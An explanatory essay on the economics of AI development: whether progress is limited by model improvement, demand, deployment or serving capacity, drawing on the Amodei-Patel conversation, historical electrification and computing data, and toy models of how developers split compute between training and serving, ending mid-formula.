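# Whether AI progress is limited by the rate of model improvement or by economic demand

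## What the question asks and what would answer it

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and on practice tasks. These models write software, answer questions and carry out work on a computer. The companies spend money from customers and investors on computing power, and use part of that power to train better models, which they then sell. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, calls this the compute feedback loop: "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $105 billion.

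People who follow the industry disagree about whether AI progress is limited by how fast models improve or by demand for them. Better models may be slow to arrive, with customers ready to pay for them as soon as they do. Or today's models may already be capable of a great deal of work that buyers haven't yet given them. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to spend more on training, because that spending earns nothing until somebody pays for the result.

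### The loop, link by link

Training spend is all the money that goes into making better models. It covers salaries, data, experiments, and the final training run, which produces the released model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

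Capability is what a model can do, measured by tests or by the work it completes. Developers can raise it by using more computing power or by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that need less computing power for the same result. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, had shrunk by a factor of 700 by 2026. Adding computing power alone tends to bring log-linear returns, meaning that each doubling adds about the same gain, so each added dollar buys less than the one before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that his company sees this pattern across a wide variety of tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises against a score.

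After training a model, a developer runs it for customers, which is called serving or inference. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, has a simple rule: a developer trains a model when the margin on each unit of use, multiplied by the use it expects over the model's life, covers the training cost. Because the decision depends on expected use, doubts about demand can hold back training before any customer has declined to buy.

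Turning revenue into new computing power is slow. Amodei estimates that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a developer has to order for customers it does not have yet. Investors' money lets developers spend ahead of revenue, but only up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors fund part of the build-out, see what the products earn, and then reconsider, and each round takes longer as the projects grow.

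### Two questions under one name

Arguments about limits often conflate what limits the value people get from existing models with what limits the arrival of better ones. To separate the two, You and Bye suggest imagining that model progress stopped tomorrow. They argue that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more firms and households adopted the technology, a process economists call diffusion. One can just as easily imagine the reverse, in which laboratories use investors' money to improve their models while customers' habits stay the same.

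Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, also treat capability and adoption separately. They think capability progress up to 2030 could slow because of data or energy shortages, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically. They report that in early 2026 over half the population used AI in some countries, while the rate was probably below 10% in large parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences between models can hardly explain a gap that large.

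The two questions are connected. Slow contract reviews at a hospital limit the value of today's models, but they delay future models only by reducing revenue or making investors doubtful. Models can also improve in ways that don't help customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the wider economy. Gains in narrow capability could speed up research while the things customers pay for keep improving at the old pace.

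### Four candidate limits

Research speed is the rate at which a developer turns money into capability. A shortage of skilled people, good data or computing power for experiments can limit it, and adding more of one may help little without more of the others.

Demand at a given capability is what customers would pay for today's models if setup were effortless and chips were plentiful. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) assume each customer has a minimum quality, below which the model is worthless to them and above which they pay. When a model falls just short of that minimum, one observer may attribute the lost sale to missing demand and another to missing ability. Holding capability fixed resolves this ambiguity by counting any sale that requires a better model under research speed.

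Deployment is the work of fitting a model into an organisation. Amodei says that selling a coding tool to large firms involves legal review, security and compliance checks, and setting up accounts for every user. He adds that executives must decide that $50 million is worth spending, then explain the plan to people two levels below them. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that models will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside organisations, which imposes another speed limit. In the same conversation, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether better models might apply what they have learned where data is easy to collect to other settings. If so, research would remove some of the deployment limit.

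Serving capacity is the computing power available to run models for customers. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text developers use to meter usage, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chips that serve customers can often run experiments too, so a shortage may show up as slow research or as long queues, depending on how the developer divides its chips.

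Financing could be a fifth entry. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because institutional investors appear willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term payments as long as its established suppliers take on part of the risk. Lenders still care about future revenue, so their willingness to lend depends on the other four entries.

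### The marginal test

A binding limit is the constraint whose loosening would raise the pace of progress most, whereas people often use "bottleneck" for anything that gets in the way. It can be found by loosening each limit a little while leaving the others alone, then comparing the gains. This test comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used it to work out which reform a struggling economy should attempt first. They ranked obstacles by the direct gain from a small reduction in each, regardless of how large the obstacle looked. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing may hardly matter in a country where few people want to invest.

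Nobody can run that experiment on a whole country, so they judged how tight a constraint was by the price people paid for the scarce thing. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and grew slowly. Savings were expensive in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate was above 30% in 1998 and the country had already borrowed as much as it could abroad. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks held more cash than local borrowers would take. A surge in money from Salvadorans abroad had no discernible effect on investment. More savings would have helped Brazil, while El Salvador was short of projects worth funding. By the same reasoning, if serving capacity is the constraint on AI, somebody should be paying a lot for it, and if chips sit unrented while prices fall, the constraint is probably something else.

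The test must specify its units, because one percent more chips and one percent more researchers cost different amounts. A developer with a budget should compare gains per dollar, while someone asking what limits the industry may prefer to compare gains from equal percentage increases.

There need not be a single limit. A course page at Stanford has a simulation in which usable computing power grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. If chip production rises far enough, energy becomes the bottleneck, and if the energy limit is then eased, memory bandwidth becomes the next one. If every input grows at the same rate, speeding up any one of them gains nothing, but speeding up all of them gains a lot. Testing the inputs one at a time would then wrongly suggest that none of them is a limit. Where inputs can partly substitute for one another, which is probably more common, several of them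 limit growth at once, and easing each one brings a different gain.

Industries can differ too. The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's observation that few animals thrive in the Sahara, and that many of those are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, because camels need so little water. Programmers may be a similar case in AI, because a developer can set up a coding tool with very little effort. Amodei says individual developers and start-ups take up such products many months before a large food distributor does. We would expect this if deployment were scarce, as water is in the Sahara, but models that were better at code than at other work would produce much the same pattern.

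The answer can change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions, which had mattered less at first, led to a banking crisis. The AI business may change faster. In September 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had indicated supply could fall roughly $100 billion short of demand the following year. Later that year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Nvidia has an interest in making demand look strong, and a few weeks of falling rental rates may not last, so neither report is strong evidence on its own.

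### The slope of returns

How much revenue does more training bring? Economists express such responses as elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues multiply elasticities along a chain of causes. If training spend affects revenue only by way of capability, the chain has two links:

elasticity of revenue to training spend = elasticity of capability to training spend × elasticity of revenue to capability

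In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $10 billion a year on training and has $20 billion in annual revenue. Spending 1% more on training raises capability by 0.2%, and 1% more capability raises revenue by 3%. The product is 0.6, so another $100 million of training, a 1% increase, raises revenue by 0.6%, or $120 million a year. At a gross margin of 50%, the developer keeps $60 million of that, and the extra training pays for itself in twenty months if the gain lasts that long.

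If demand weakens so that 1% more capability brings only 1% more revenue, the product falls to 0.2. The extra $100 million of training then brings in $40 million a year, less than half its cost even before paying for serving. It would bring in the same amount if demand stayed strong but research became a third as productive, so a developer watching only the slope could not tell weaker demand from less productive research. Full data centres could also flatten the slope, because a better model could then earn more only through higher prices or cheaper serving.

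Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale does not change how strongly revenue responds to spending. A test that spreads out scores at the top makes capability look more responsive to spending and revenue look less responsive to capability, by the same factor, so the two effects cancel when the responses are multiplied. Diminishing returns on a benchmark therefore do not prove diminishing returns in revenue.

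The harder problem is estimating the revenue half of the formula. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, estimated the elasticity of willingness to pay with respect to capability at 3.46 for the United States, 3.19 for China and 1.98 for the European Union, using three yearly observations for each region. It measured capability by the score on one test, MMMU, which combines images and text, and used investment as a proxy for what customers would pay. The study acknowledges that this proxy is a concern. If investors were too optimistic, the estimates are too high. These data are too limited to rule out the weak-demand case in the invented example.

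One developer's slope also differs from the industry's. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can change models by editing a single line. A frontier version (one in the top tenth by capability when it enters) loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, and four fifths of that loss goes to newer versions from rivals. Some of what a better model earns there comes from competitors, so the industry gains less than the developer does. But the market also grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than it had originally, with a tiny share of a much larger market.

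### What each limit predicts

Nobody can loosen the limits one at a time, so most of the evidence has to come from symptoms, such as how quickly customers switch to new models. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, but does not decay in translation. Quick switching suggests that customers want more capability than they have and face few obstacles to changing models. Slow switching is ambiguous. Older models may be good enough for translation, which would point to demand as the limit. But a large enterprise with tested integrations (a group mostly missing from OpenRouter's data) may keep an older model because switching is a chore, which would point to deployment.

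Idle chips also fit weak demand and slow deployment about equally well, unless we know whether buyers are still held up by their own security reviews. Each prediction below assumes that only one limit is binding, and the predictions are more useful together than separately.

| Symptom | Research speed binds | Demand at a given capability binds | Deployment binds | Serving capacity binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
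| Prices | The best model commands a wide premium over older ones | Model prices and chip rents fall, and the cuts bring little extra use | Discounts do little; pay for integration specialists rises | Chip rents rise; model prices stop falling or go up |
| Idle capacity | Little, since spare chips go to experiments, unless people or data are the scarce input | Chips stand unrented | Chips and paid accounts go unused while firms finish setting up | Almost none |
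| Waiting customers | Some hold off for a better model | None | Many, in pilots and security reviews | Many, facing queues, usage caps or refused orders |
| Speed of switching to new models | Fast | Slow, or towards cheaper models | Slow in large firms, fast among individuals | Uneven: rationing slows it, and customers go wherever there is room |
| Revenue after a release | Jumps across the industry, then flattens until the next release | Moves between developers; the total barely changes | Climbs over many months, even with no further release | Rises when new data centres open, or when prices go up |

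## Arguments and history: slow adoption or missing abilities

When a firm pays for a capable model but rarely uses it, the firm may be slow to change its habits, or the model may be unable to do the work. An outsider sees the same low usage in either case. In a February 2026 conversation, Amodei, who sells models to large companies, and Patel, who has tried for years to use them in a small one, disagreed about which explanation matters more.

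### Two exponentials and a hiring argument

Amodei described capability as one fast exponential and adoption as "another fast exponential that's downstream of that". He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. He said projects are held up by legal and security reviews at large firms, and by small jobs such as changing security permissions or rewriting an old program that checks code before release. He told Patel that the model can do the rewriting, but a person has to ask it to.

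As evidence he cited Anthropic's revenue, which he said grew roughly tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Adoption at that rate is not slow by ordinary standards. But Anthropic was improving its models throughout, so the figures don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of customers starting to use abilities that models already had.

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. He argued that an AI system is easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It can read the company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies share what they know. An employer also has to vet only one copy, while every new hire is a separate risk. Yet by his figure, firms still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, and he concluded that people must be able to do something the AI can't.

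He thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He has also tried giving language models text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates their work at about seven out of ten and has found no way to coach them to improve, so he still hires people.

The hiring argument is easier to check when written out. A firm gains by taking on a worker, human or artificial, when

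value of the work > running cost + cost of setting up

Patel argues that both costs are lower for AI, so if firms still prefer people, the value of the AI's work must be lower too. This reasoning is sound if set-up is cheap, but he counts the cost of adding another copy, not the cost of setting up the first. A company hiring another accountant already has contracts, payroll, managers and rules about who answers for mistakes. It has few of these for an AI system and must create them before the first copy can do useful work. Firms could therefore keep hiring people for some years even if AI would be cheaper once these arrangements were in place.

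That reply holds only until firms have done the groundwork. After that, they should hire fewer people for any task the model does well, and if they don't, Patel is right. His own business is hard for Amodei to explain, because it has no procurement department and Patel badly wants the tools to work. Setting them up takes him little effort, and he still prefers people. But this is one small business, and it doesn't show how much of the world's work resembles picking clips.

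Amodei's best counterexample is programming. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code, and that customers seldom complain that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, lacks a year's experience at their firm. It can read the firm's code instead. Patel replied that a codebase is a written record of what a newcomer needs to know, and that he wasn't sure how many other jobs have one. This seems right, but it makes slow adoption harder to distinguish from missing abilities. The problem of choosing clips might be solved through deployment, if a firm paid someone to write down what its best editors know, or through research, if a developer built a model that learns this by watching them.

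Amodei also conceded that a missing ability was holding back deployment. When Patel asked when a model could do a video editor's job, Amodei said it would need to operate a computer screen as a person does, and that weakness in this was "one of the things that's actually blocking deployment". He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of such tasks, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter, and he thought models still had to become more reliable. Patel accepted that adoption could cause a slight slowdown.

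Amodei and Patel differ mainly over how much slow adoption and missing abilities each matter. Amodei guessed that models would be able to do the editor's job within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five, and this uncertainty is one reason he limits his orders for data centres. Patel thought the same facts were compatible with a ten-year wait.

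Amodei said that many large firms took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, and moved much faster than they had when Anthropic offered them plain access to its models. The length of a review apparently depends on how much the customer wants the product. If so, some of the delay that looks like a deployment limit would shrink as models improve, even without procurement reform.

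### Four stages, each with its own speed

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the slow-adoption view at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the title doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect transformative effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their assumptions).

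They divide the spread of AI through the economy into four stages, and Narayanan gives an example of each in slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals try the products, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms adapt. But a product has to work reliably, whereas a model can impress people by succeeding some of the time. Users also need practice, and firms may have to reorganise or wait for new rules. Benchmarks measure only the first stage, so Narayanan is not impressed when models pass the bar exam, because lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions.

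In September 2025, the two published a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test with news about models. Evidence about use is more relevant, and they report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

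That is good evidence that people can ignore a better model for a long time, but weak evidence for a delay of decades. The obstacle was having to choose the model from a menu, and use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks the model automatically.

Their examples from institutions are stronger. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. In law and scientific research, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues, rivals use their productivity gains to compete harder, which leaves society little better off. For example, two opposing law firms might each buy an AI system to write longer briefs. Both would pay the AI developer, so slow benefits to society needn't mean weak demand.

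*AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects are gradual, that doesn't put it in the same class as past technologies. The logic is fair, but it doesn't settle how fast adoption will be. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They still think obstacles outside the laboratory would remain, because a better technical design can't remove them.

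### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, though he shares the optimism of people who work on the technology. He guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. One reason is cost disease, the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. Much of GDP already comes from government or subsidised services, and Cowen doubts that these will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

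Another reason is that people become the bottleneck. Cowen argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit would be how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. In his talk with Amodei, Patel pointed out, without mentioning Cowen, that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. A model that proposed better drugs would get more cures out of the same number of trials, even if approval were no faster.

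Cowen also relies on the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. In a simple version, a report is good only if an AI and a person both do their parts well, and the person succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the AI's success rate from 90% to 99% increases the share of good reports from 72% to 79%, and even a perfect AI would only bring it to 80%. Cowen concludes that when AI works with people, most of its extra intelligence will be wasted. If he is right, better models bring in little more revenue from customers who pair AI with people, and the returns to training are poor no matter how well the research goes.

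His argument loses its force where the AI can also do the person's part, and he makes an exception for specialised calculations that need no human collaborator. New firms could also use AI where existing ones are slow to adopt it. Patel suggested that if JPMorgan or Moderna turned down brilliant AI systems, the systems would start their own companies. That is speculative, but ordinary start-ups can already organise themselves around today's models. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a more sceptical view from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which argued that commentators wrongly expect adoption to feed on itself because the technology might.

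Half a percentage point of extra annual growth would add about $150 billion of output in the first year to an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one. The gains accumulate, so after five years output would be around $750 billion a year higher. Developers could collect a great deal of revenue from that while growth statistics hardly changed. Someone can therefore accept Cowen's forecast and still expect developers to afford much larger training budgets.

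### Forty years of electric motors

People who think slow adoption is the limit often cite electricity, which by Cowen's estimate arguably took up to forty years to spread. *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David, compares computers to electric generators to explain why rapid innovation could coincide with disappointing productivity. American factories are a good case to examine because the figures are unusually complete. The table combines shares of factory power from Devine (1983), *From Shafts to Wires*; David and Wright (2003), *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*; and, for 1899, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work. The productivity figures are Devine's.

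| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. By 1919 motors supplied half the power, yet output per hour had risen only 28% over the previous twenty years. It rose 72% over the next ten years. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing in the 1920s, so the cause was probably something that most factories had in common.

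According to Devine, a single engine in a steam-powered factory turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network ran all day, even when few machines were in use. At first, owners who bought electric motors replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft.

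The large gains came when owners fitted a motor to each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But few owners could justify the cost of replacing a factory that still worked, and David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to this.

The technology was also lacking for much of the period, so deployment was probably not the only limit. Until 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower. Devine reports that in 1891 the lecturer Louis Bell told engineers that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but that large plants did better to keep their steam engines. Electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially. Many owners who stayed with steam in the 1890s were waiting for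 a better and cheaper product, as Patel is with AI.

Rising wages also gave employers a new reason to save labour just as cheap power arrived. David and Wright put the real hourly wage of industrial workers after 1920 at 50 to 70% above its level a decade earlier, following the end of mass immigration from Europe. The forty years therefore combine several delays with different causes and are not a natural speed of adoption.

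Other countries electrified their factories faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japanese factories already used it more widely than American ones by 1930. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never had steam engines, and went straight from hand looms to power looms when they bought electric motors. A start-up today is in much the same position as those workshops because it has no old procedures to replace, while a bank is more like the mill in Connecticut.

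### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers are a more recent case in which firms bought the technology quickly but were slow to benefit from it. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) repeats the economist Robert Solow's remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1979, computing equipment supplied about 0.6% to 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their equipment, depending on how broadly the category is defined. By 1990 the share had reached 13.8%, according to figures that David and Wright cite.

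Their explanation resembles the one for factories that attached electric motors to their old line shafts. Many firms used personal computers as terminals for existing mainframes, or for new tasks such as desktop publishing, without reorganising work. Manufacturers still sold many computers in the meantime. An AI developer likewise earns revenue when a customer buys, though the customer's productivity may improve years later or never, so the slow productivity gains of the 1980s are weak evidence that AI revenue will grow slowly.

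Economy-wide statistics can also lag because the sectors that first adopt a technology are a small part of the economy. The IMF cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that this is why the gains from steam came only after 1830. Early users could have benefited greatly without a noticeable effect on the totals. Computing's gains were faster and larger than those of early steam, so the delay seems to vary even among the most important technologies.

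The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call one part of the delay the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm spends $10 million of staff time on tidying its records and retraining people to use AI. Statisticians count the hours as an input but don't count the better-organised firm as an output, so measured productivity falls. Later, this uncounted investment helps the firm produce more, and measured productivity growth is higher than true growth. The name comes from the graph of measured productivity, which dips and then climbs like a J.

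In that account, the early dip is partly a measurement error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that firms also suffer real losses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data from manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, and their productivity fell at first. An earlier Census Bureau version of the paper also reports lower short-run profitability. By 2021, according to MIT Sloan, adopters tended to outperform other firms in productivity and market share.

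The later growth is an average for early adopters that got through the initial losses, so the odds are somewhat worse for a manager deciding whether to begin. The study also covers factory systems from before ChatGPT. An assistant that drafts emails probably disrupts a business less than a system that controls a production line, and may bring a smaller dip. Some of a developer's customers may cancel before they reach the climb in the J-curve, and revenue figures can hide this risk for a while because customers pay during the dip.

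### When the new technology keeps improving

David and Wright thought it reasonable to say in the late 1990s that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. But they denied that anyone could infer from the history of electricity that a surge in productivity must follow, or how fast computers would spread. The same caution applies to AI. Past delays make it unwise to conclude from weak productivity figures that models are useless, but we would see the same figures if models couldn't do most of the work.

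Rapid improvement makes the comparison harder, partly because it can either speed up or slow down adoption. As AI improves, more firms find it worth the trouble of setting up, as did the customers who hurried Claude Code through procurement. But a buyer who expects a much better model in six months has a reason to put off expensive integration work that the new model might make unnecessary. David and Wright collect several causes of delay from economic models, including adaptations that have to wait for progress in the underlying technology and risks to adopters that decline only as suppliers improve it.

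Fast improvement isn't unique to AI, however. Critics had already told David that computers advanced too quickly to be compared with electricity, and he offered further evidence to those who thought the two had little in common. The better reason to doubt the analogy is that models can do some of the deployment work themselves. A coding model can rewrite old software that hinders its deployment, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign a factory. Amodei's example of the release-checking program shows both the extent and the limit of this ability, since somebody in the firm still had to decide on the change and ask for it. Models can greatly shorten the work without affecting the decision, and the history of air traffic control suggests that some decisions take decades.

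### If models stopped improving tomorrow

You and Bye's thought experiment, in which model progress stops and everything else continues, helps to separate the two sides because each side's argument implies a different path for revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect revenue to grow for many years, as companies built better products around the same models and organisations learned to use them. AI developers already pay for some of this work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that OpenAI's engineers have helped the tractor maker John Deere and individual farmers to get personalised advice on applying pesticide.

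Amodei's account suggests a shorter period of growth, since he thinks large firms trail start-ups by many months rather than decades. If Patel is right, revenue would flatten once customers had handed over the tasks that models do well, and firms would keep hiring people for the rest. Cowen would probably expect little difference at first, because he thinks people working with AI waste most of its extra intelligence.

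A year of revenue might not be enough to tell whether slow adoption or missing abilities is the limit. For example, an industry might be earning $100 billion a year when model progress stops. In the slow-adoption case, existing models could eventually support $1 trillion a year, and revenue rises by 5% of the remaining gap each year. In the missing-abilities case, they could support only $150 billion, but revenue rises by 90% of the remaining gap each year. Revenue after one year is $145 billion in both cases. After five years, it is about $304 billion in the first case and $150 billion in the second.

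Start-ups and individual programmers would give an earlier sign because they adopt fastest. They face few reviews and have little to reorganise, so their use should level off first, at about the limit of what the models can do. If their spending on models levelled off at a small fraction of what they pay people for similar work, large firms would probably stop at a similar level once they caught up, and only better models would raise it. If their use kept climbing for years on unchanged models, the industry would have a lot to gain from deployment alone, though an individual developer might still need to train new models to keep its customers from leaving for rivals.

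## Models of how much a developer should spend on training

A developer can use a chip to serve customers now or to train a model it hopes to sell next year. The best way to divide its chips depends mostly on how much extra revenue more training would bring, which nobody knows well. Economic models of this choice differ in detail, but each assumes or implies a value for that extra revenue.

### Amodei's $100 billion firm

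When Patel asked how AI developers would ever make a profit, Amodei described an imaginary firm. It pays $100 billion a year for computing power and uses half of it for training. The other half serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, so the firm makes a $50 billion profit. He stressed that these were round numbers for a toy model, not Anthropic's accounts.

The firm has ordered its chips in advance, so it can move some to research if demand is lower than it expected, and it has to take some from research if demand is higher. The table shows both cases, assuming that every dollar spent on serving customers brings in $3.

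| Serving that customers want | Revenue | Left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion (as planned) | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

The firm has its largest research budget in the year it loses money. Amodei concluded that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand", and that a loss means the developer overestimated it. This is slightly too strong, because the firm in the middle row forecast demand perfectly and still made $50 billion. Amodei also said that perfect forecasts would bring a profit every year, so an underestimate explains only the profit above the plan.

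The firm can make a profit only if the share of its computing power used for training is below its gross margin, which is two thirds here. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's gross margin in late 2025 was only about 30%. A firm with that margin that split $100 billion of computing power evenly between training and serving customers would lose about $29 billion, however well it forecast demand.

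If the toy model is roughly right, a developer's losses don't imply that its research is going badly. Weak demand gives researchers more chips at first and slows them only later, when the developer orders less computing power or investors lose patience.

Amodei also told Patel that demand, not the developer, determines the split. That is true in the weak year, when nobody will buy the spare capacity. But in the strong year, the developer could choose to keep $50 billion for training and either raise prices or leave some customers waiting.

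### Why the split falls somewhere in the middle

Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% as a given. If AI progress is fast and more spending speeds it up, he said, a developer should put more than half of its computing power into training and forget about profit for now.

Amodei's answer was that training has log-linear returns, meaning each doubling of spending adds about the same amount of capability. Raising training spending from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by 1.4, which is about half a doubling. If the firm had been spending only $5 billion, the same $20 billion would have bought 2.3 doublings, and nearly five times the gain in capability. Returns on serving don't decline this way while customers are waiting, because each extra dollar still brings in $3. The first dollars spent on training are therefore worth more than dollars spent on serving, and the last ones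 are worth less, so the best split lies between the extremes. He added that a developer that trained nothing would fall behind and lose its customers, while one that served nobody couldn't raise money for next year's chips.

Patel replied that even diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high. He had a point, because log-linear returns guarantee that more training spending eventually stops being worthwhile, but they don't determine when. Amodei gave no formula for that point, but the firm he described is simple enough that one can be derived.

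Let R be annual revenue, S serving spend, T training spend, and e the elasticity of revenue to training spend. While customers are waiting, revenue rises in proportion to serving, so another dollar of serving earns R/S. Another dollar of training raises T by the fraction 1/T. That raises revenue by the fraction e/T, which is eR/T dollars. The developer should move money towards whichever earns more until the two are equal:

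R/S = eR/T, and therefore T/S = e

Revenue cancels out, so the best split is the same for a large developer and a small one. Amodei's even split is right only if e equals 1, meaning that 1% more training brings 1% more revenue.

Once every willing customer has been served, spending more on serving earns nothing, so another dollar of training is worthwhile if it earns back more than a dollar, which requires eR/T > 1. If the developer must also buy chips to serve the customers that a better model attracts, it should multiply the left side by its gross margin. The next table applies both tests to the $100 billion firm, starting from the even split.

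| Elasticity e | Another dollar of training earns | Best split if customers are waiting | Worth another dollar if demand is exhausted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.60 | $17 billion training, $83 billion serving | No |
| 0.6 | $1.80 | $37.5 billion training, $62.5 billion serving | Yes |
| 1.0 | $3.00 | $50 billion each | Yes |

A developer with a queue of customers therefore needs each dollar spent on training to earn more than the $3 it could earn from serving, compared with $1 if there is no queue. At an elasticity of 0.6, the firm should spend less on training if serving capacity is short and more if customers have all they want.

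Weak demand doesn't always favour training, though, because it also lowers R. In the year when customers want only $30 billion of serving, revenue is $90 billion and training spending is already $70 billion, so another dollar of training pays only if e is above 0.78. The firm has already paid for its spare chips, so it may as well train with them, but it should probably order fewer for the following year.

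A developer doesn't need to know e very precisely. If the true elasticity is 0.6 and stays constant, the even split brings in $150 billion and the best split about $158 billion. If it is 0.2, the best split brings in about $201 billion, and the firm is giving up a quarter of its potential revenue by spending so much on training.

The elasticity itself may be lower while there is a queue, since full data centres limit what a better model can earn.

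### Customers with quality thresholds

Usually a developer is between the extremes of having more customers than it can serve and having no buyers left, and it can sell more by cutting its price. Hao and Merrill built this into a model in May 2026 and used assumptions about customers to derive how revenue responds to training.

Their developer has no competitors. It chooses how many parameters its model has (the adjustable numbers that training sets), how much data to train on, and how many tokens to sell. The price it can charge is

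price per token = ω × f(quality) − δ × tokens sold

where ω and δ are constants and quality is their measure of capability. Selling more tokens lowers the price, and a better model raises the price at every level of sales.

The function f depends on the minimum quality that each customer will pay for, and the parameter γ (gamma) describes how those minimums are spread out. At γ = −1, each equal step in quality wins as many new customers as the last, and f is a straight line. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality wins the same number, and f is a logarithm. When γ is above zero, the developer eventually runs out of new customers. At γ = 1, for example, f never exceeds 1, however good the model gets. Hao and Merrill consider γ = 0 a reasonable default but are very uncertain about it. Amodei's log-linear returns would also correspond to γ = 0 if customers paid in proportion to test scores.

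Quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, and it rises slowly. With the exponent of 0.3 that they use, doubling both raises quality by 23% and takes four times as much computation. The developer's costs are

cost = (6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens sold) / E

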